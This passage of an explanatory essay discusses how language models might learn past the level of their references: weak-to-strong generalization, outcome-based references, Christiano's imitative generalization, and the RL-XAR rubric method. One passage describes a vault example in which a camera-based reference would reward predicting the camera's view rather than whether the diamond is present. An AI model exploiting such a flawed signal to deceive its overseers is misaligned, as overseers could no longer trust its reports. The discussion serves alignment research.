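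*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Its bounds on the strong model's error depend on how good the weak supervisor is and how closely training fits the supervisor's labels. For regression, it also proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the disagreement between them, so a strong model that copies its supervisor exactly has no guaranteed advantage. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the strong model's error is at most 0.20.

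Burns and colleagues improved the results by adding a training term that strengthens the model's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, the share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. VeriFree's weighting faintly resembles this, since it reduces the imitation term when the policy assigns the reference a low probability. But VeriFree still gives less reward to a trace that leads away from the reference, so it doesn't encourage departures from it.

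Reinforcement learning may draw out existing knowledge in a similar way. That would help explain why, in Rahman and colleagues' experiments, wrong answer keys in mathematics harmed Qwen models so much less than Llama models. A weak signal seems to help most when the model already has most of the knowledge it needs.

The comparison with human references is imperfect, and Burns and colleagues give two reasons to expect worse results when the supervisors are people. First, large models may find it hard to imitate a small model's mistakes, but they have read enough human writing to imitate human mistakes easily. In the paper's experiments, large models generalized better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. Second, the large models had seen plenty of human-level work in pretraining, which may have made the correct behaviour easy to elicit. A model learning to outperform people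 would have seen fewer examples of such performance, and perhaps none.

### References that record more than a judge could see

A reference may reflect far more work than a judge can put into grading. A mathematician might work on a proof for a year, while a judge has an hour to grade the policy's attempt. Yang and colleagues note that when tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, evaluators may need help from models to find errors at all. In such cases, the limit set by the author's ability can be higher than the limit set by the judge's, even though good work is usually easier to recognise than to produce.

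A model can learn to surpass human experts if its references record outcomes rather than the experts' judgments. Suppose the reference for a scan is the biopsy result that arrives a week later, instead of the radiologist's report. The policy then learns to predict whether there was a tumour rather than what the radiologist would write, and a trace that finds a tumour the radiologist missed earns more reward. This works even if nobody knew the answer when the scan was taken. Weather records, election results and records of machine failures can serve as references in the same way.

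When the references are outcomes, the log-probability reward's tendency to make the policy match the split among them becomes useful. If 80% of patients with a certain record recover, and nothing in the record distinguishes them from those who don't, the correct forecast is a 0.8 probability of recovery. The probability reward would instead train the policy to predict recovery with certainty.

Outcome references can also be incomplete or wrong. A hospital records what happened to patients who had surgery but not what would have happened to them without it. A policy can therefore learn to predict results very well and still give poor advice about whether to operate. The record can also be wrong in a way that favours deception. In the vault example, a reference taken from the camera a month later would reward predictions of what the camera shows, whether or not the diamond is there. The owner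 would provide a much better reference by opening the vault and examining the diamond.

### Explanations that people can use elsewhere

Christiano has also proposed imitative generalization, which aims to get past human limits while keeping people in charge of how a model extends its knowledge to new cases. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, illustrates it with photographs of dogs. Suppose every husky in a labelled set of photos is standing on snow, and people want labels for new photos in which some huskies are on grass. A neural network might learn that a photo with a white lower half shows a husky. People would find this rule absurd, but it is consistent with the labels.

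Imitative generalization searches for an explanation z that people can read, such as a written guide to the breeds. It chooses the z with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(y|x,z),

where P(z) is how plausible people find the explanation, and P(y|x,z) is the probability they would give the known label y for photo x if they relied on it. Since the search would need too many human judgements, models learn to imitate them. People then use the chosen guide to label some of the new photos, and another model learns from those labels to do the rest.

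Suppose "huskies look like large, fluffy wolves" and "huskies have white lower halves" predict the known labels equally well. If people give them prior probabilities of 0.05 and 0.001, the first description leads by log 50, or about 3.9. To win, the second description would have to raise the total log-probability of the labels by more than that.

The sum contains the same quantity as a log-probability reward, the log-probability of a known answer given some text z. The two methods use it differently:

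| | Log-probability reward | Imitative generalization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What z covers | One question | A whole set of questions |
| Whose probabilities count | The scoring model's | Those of people who read z, or of models that imitate them |
| Check on whether z is plausible | None | People's prior |
| Use of z after the search | None, since the policy writes a new trace for each question | People apply it to questions they couldn't answer before |

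A computer can search more data than a person could read in a lifetime, so the chosen explanation could contain knowledge that nobody had before. People using it would give better answers than they could alone, roughly as if they had learned from all the data themselves. This way past the ceiling doesn't depend on the model spontaneously becoming a direct translator.

In Christiano's scheme, an explanation also counts only if people can predict the labels from it. A likelihood reward has no such requirement, and a scoring model may assign a reference a higher probability after a trace for reasons that no reader could follow. A developer could bring the reward closer to Christiano's scheme by scoring each trace with a model trained to imitate people's predictions. The reward would still leave out the prior, and each trace would still cover only one question.

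Imitative generalization remains a research proposal. The hardest problem is finding a form for z that people can understand and that can hold everything a neural network could learn. Much of what a network learns from photographs may be nearly impossible to put into words. One suggestion for z is a neural network with notes on what each part does, but people would have to detect wrong notes from the network's structure. People are also poor at assigning priors to large collections of claims, so they would probably need help from other AI systems.

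### References below the model's level

Models' answers are already better than experts' on some tasks. OpenAI, which built HealthBench, reported in 2025 that its models' answers scored higher on the benchmark than answers physicians wrote without help. Physicians who could see the models' answers improved on those from September 2024 models, but couldn't improve on those from April 2025 models. A physician's unaided reply could therefore be a poor training target for a chatbot. This doesn't show that the models were better doctors, because writing replies for a chatbot isn't a physician's usual work.

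Physicians wrote the criteria by which the models ranked above other physicians. This is good evidence that experts can recognise better answers than they write, and it favours rubrics over references on such tasks. A hospital could also ask physicians to edit the model's answers and use the results as references, but this would work only as long as the edits improve the answers.

Translation is a similar case. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024), Xu and colleagues compared human reference translations with translations by strong models, using automatic quality measures that don't use a reference. The human translation often scored lower. They therefore treated it as one candidate among several, so that training could steer the model away from it when another scored higher. The measures are trained models that may favour machine translations, so it is uncertain how much worse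 the human translations were.

Persuasion can be measured by what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues report in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. If a developer used the canvassers' scripts as references, a likelihood reward would train such a system to predict less effective appeals. In this case the limit might be welcome, since many people would rather AI systems weren't more persuasive than any human.

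These comparisons show that the ceiling can already matter in practice. They don't show that training toward references took the models past the experts, because commercial models learn from many sources, including human preferences and automatic checks.

### When a reward can't tell human writing from the model's

Li and colleagues recently tested what happens as a policy approaches its references. Their method, RL-XAR, uses rubrics to learn from expert writing. One model drafts instructions for writing rubrics, and another revises them until experts' text scores higher than the policy's on the resulting rubrics. The policy then trains to score well on those rubrics, and the cycle repeats until the rubrics no longer show a gap. As with RARO's critic, the expert text shapes a judge instead of serving as a target to predict.

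Before any such training, ordinary model judges preferred model-written sections of scientific papers to the human originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With standard rubrics, the models won every time. Li and colleagues expect expert writing to be better, so they treat this as a failure of the judges. The table shows scores on the learned rubrics, scaled so that the human original gets 10. For paper sections, it shows the lowest score from three rounds of rubrics.

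| Writer | Paper sections | Stories | Wikipedia sections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human original | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after RL-XAR | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Best other model | 9.4 | 6.8 | 8.9 |

No model reaches 10, but that result is hard to interpret because the method selects the rubrics that score human text furthest above a model's. If a policy wrote something better than the original, the next round would search for criteria on which the original still scored higher. Models did outscore the human originals in some rounds. On the second-round rubrics, eight of the ten models tested did so, including Qwen3.5-27B before training. Those rubrics targeted the remaining weaknesses of one trained model, so this is weak evidence that the others wrote better than people.

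In a further experiment on stories, Li and colleagues trained the policy and the rubric writer at the same time. Eventually the learned reward could no longer separate the policy's stories from the human ones. Yet on a fixed rubric from the earlier experiments, the policy scored 6.0, compared with 10 for the human stories and 8.2 for the policy trained in separate stages. A reward that can't distinguish the two kinds of story may therefore have reached the limit of what it can detect while the policy still writes well below the level of the human authors.

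The method also depends on having good authors. Li and colleagues applied their rubrics to human papers of different quality and compared each group with GPT-5.6. High-quality papers led by 1.39 points, medium-quality papers by 0.95 and low-quality papers by 0.37. This suggests that the rubrics measure more than whether a person wrote the text. It also suggests that as models improve, fewer authors will be far enough ahead for models to learn from this comparison.

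RL-XAR lets a policy depart from the human authors' style. After training on stories, the policy's average sentence length rose from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals, and its rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2. A likelihood reward would probably have penalised such a large departure. The longer sentences may not be an improvement, and Li and colleagues treat them as a distortion to correct.

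They also ran small blind tests with themselves as the readers. They preferred the trained policy to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. These results show a clear improvement over the starting model, but the readers never compared the policy's text with the human originals.
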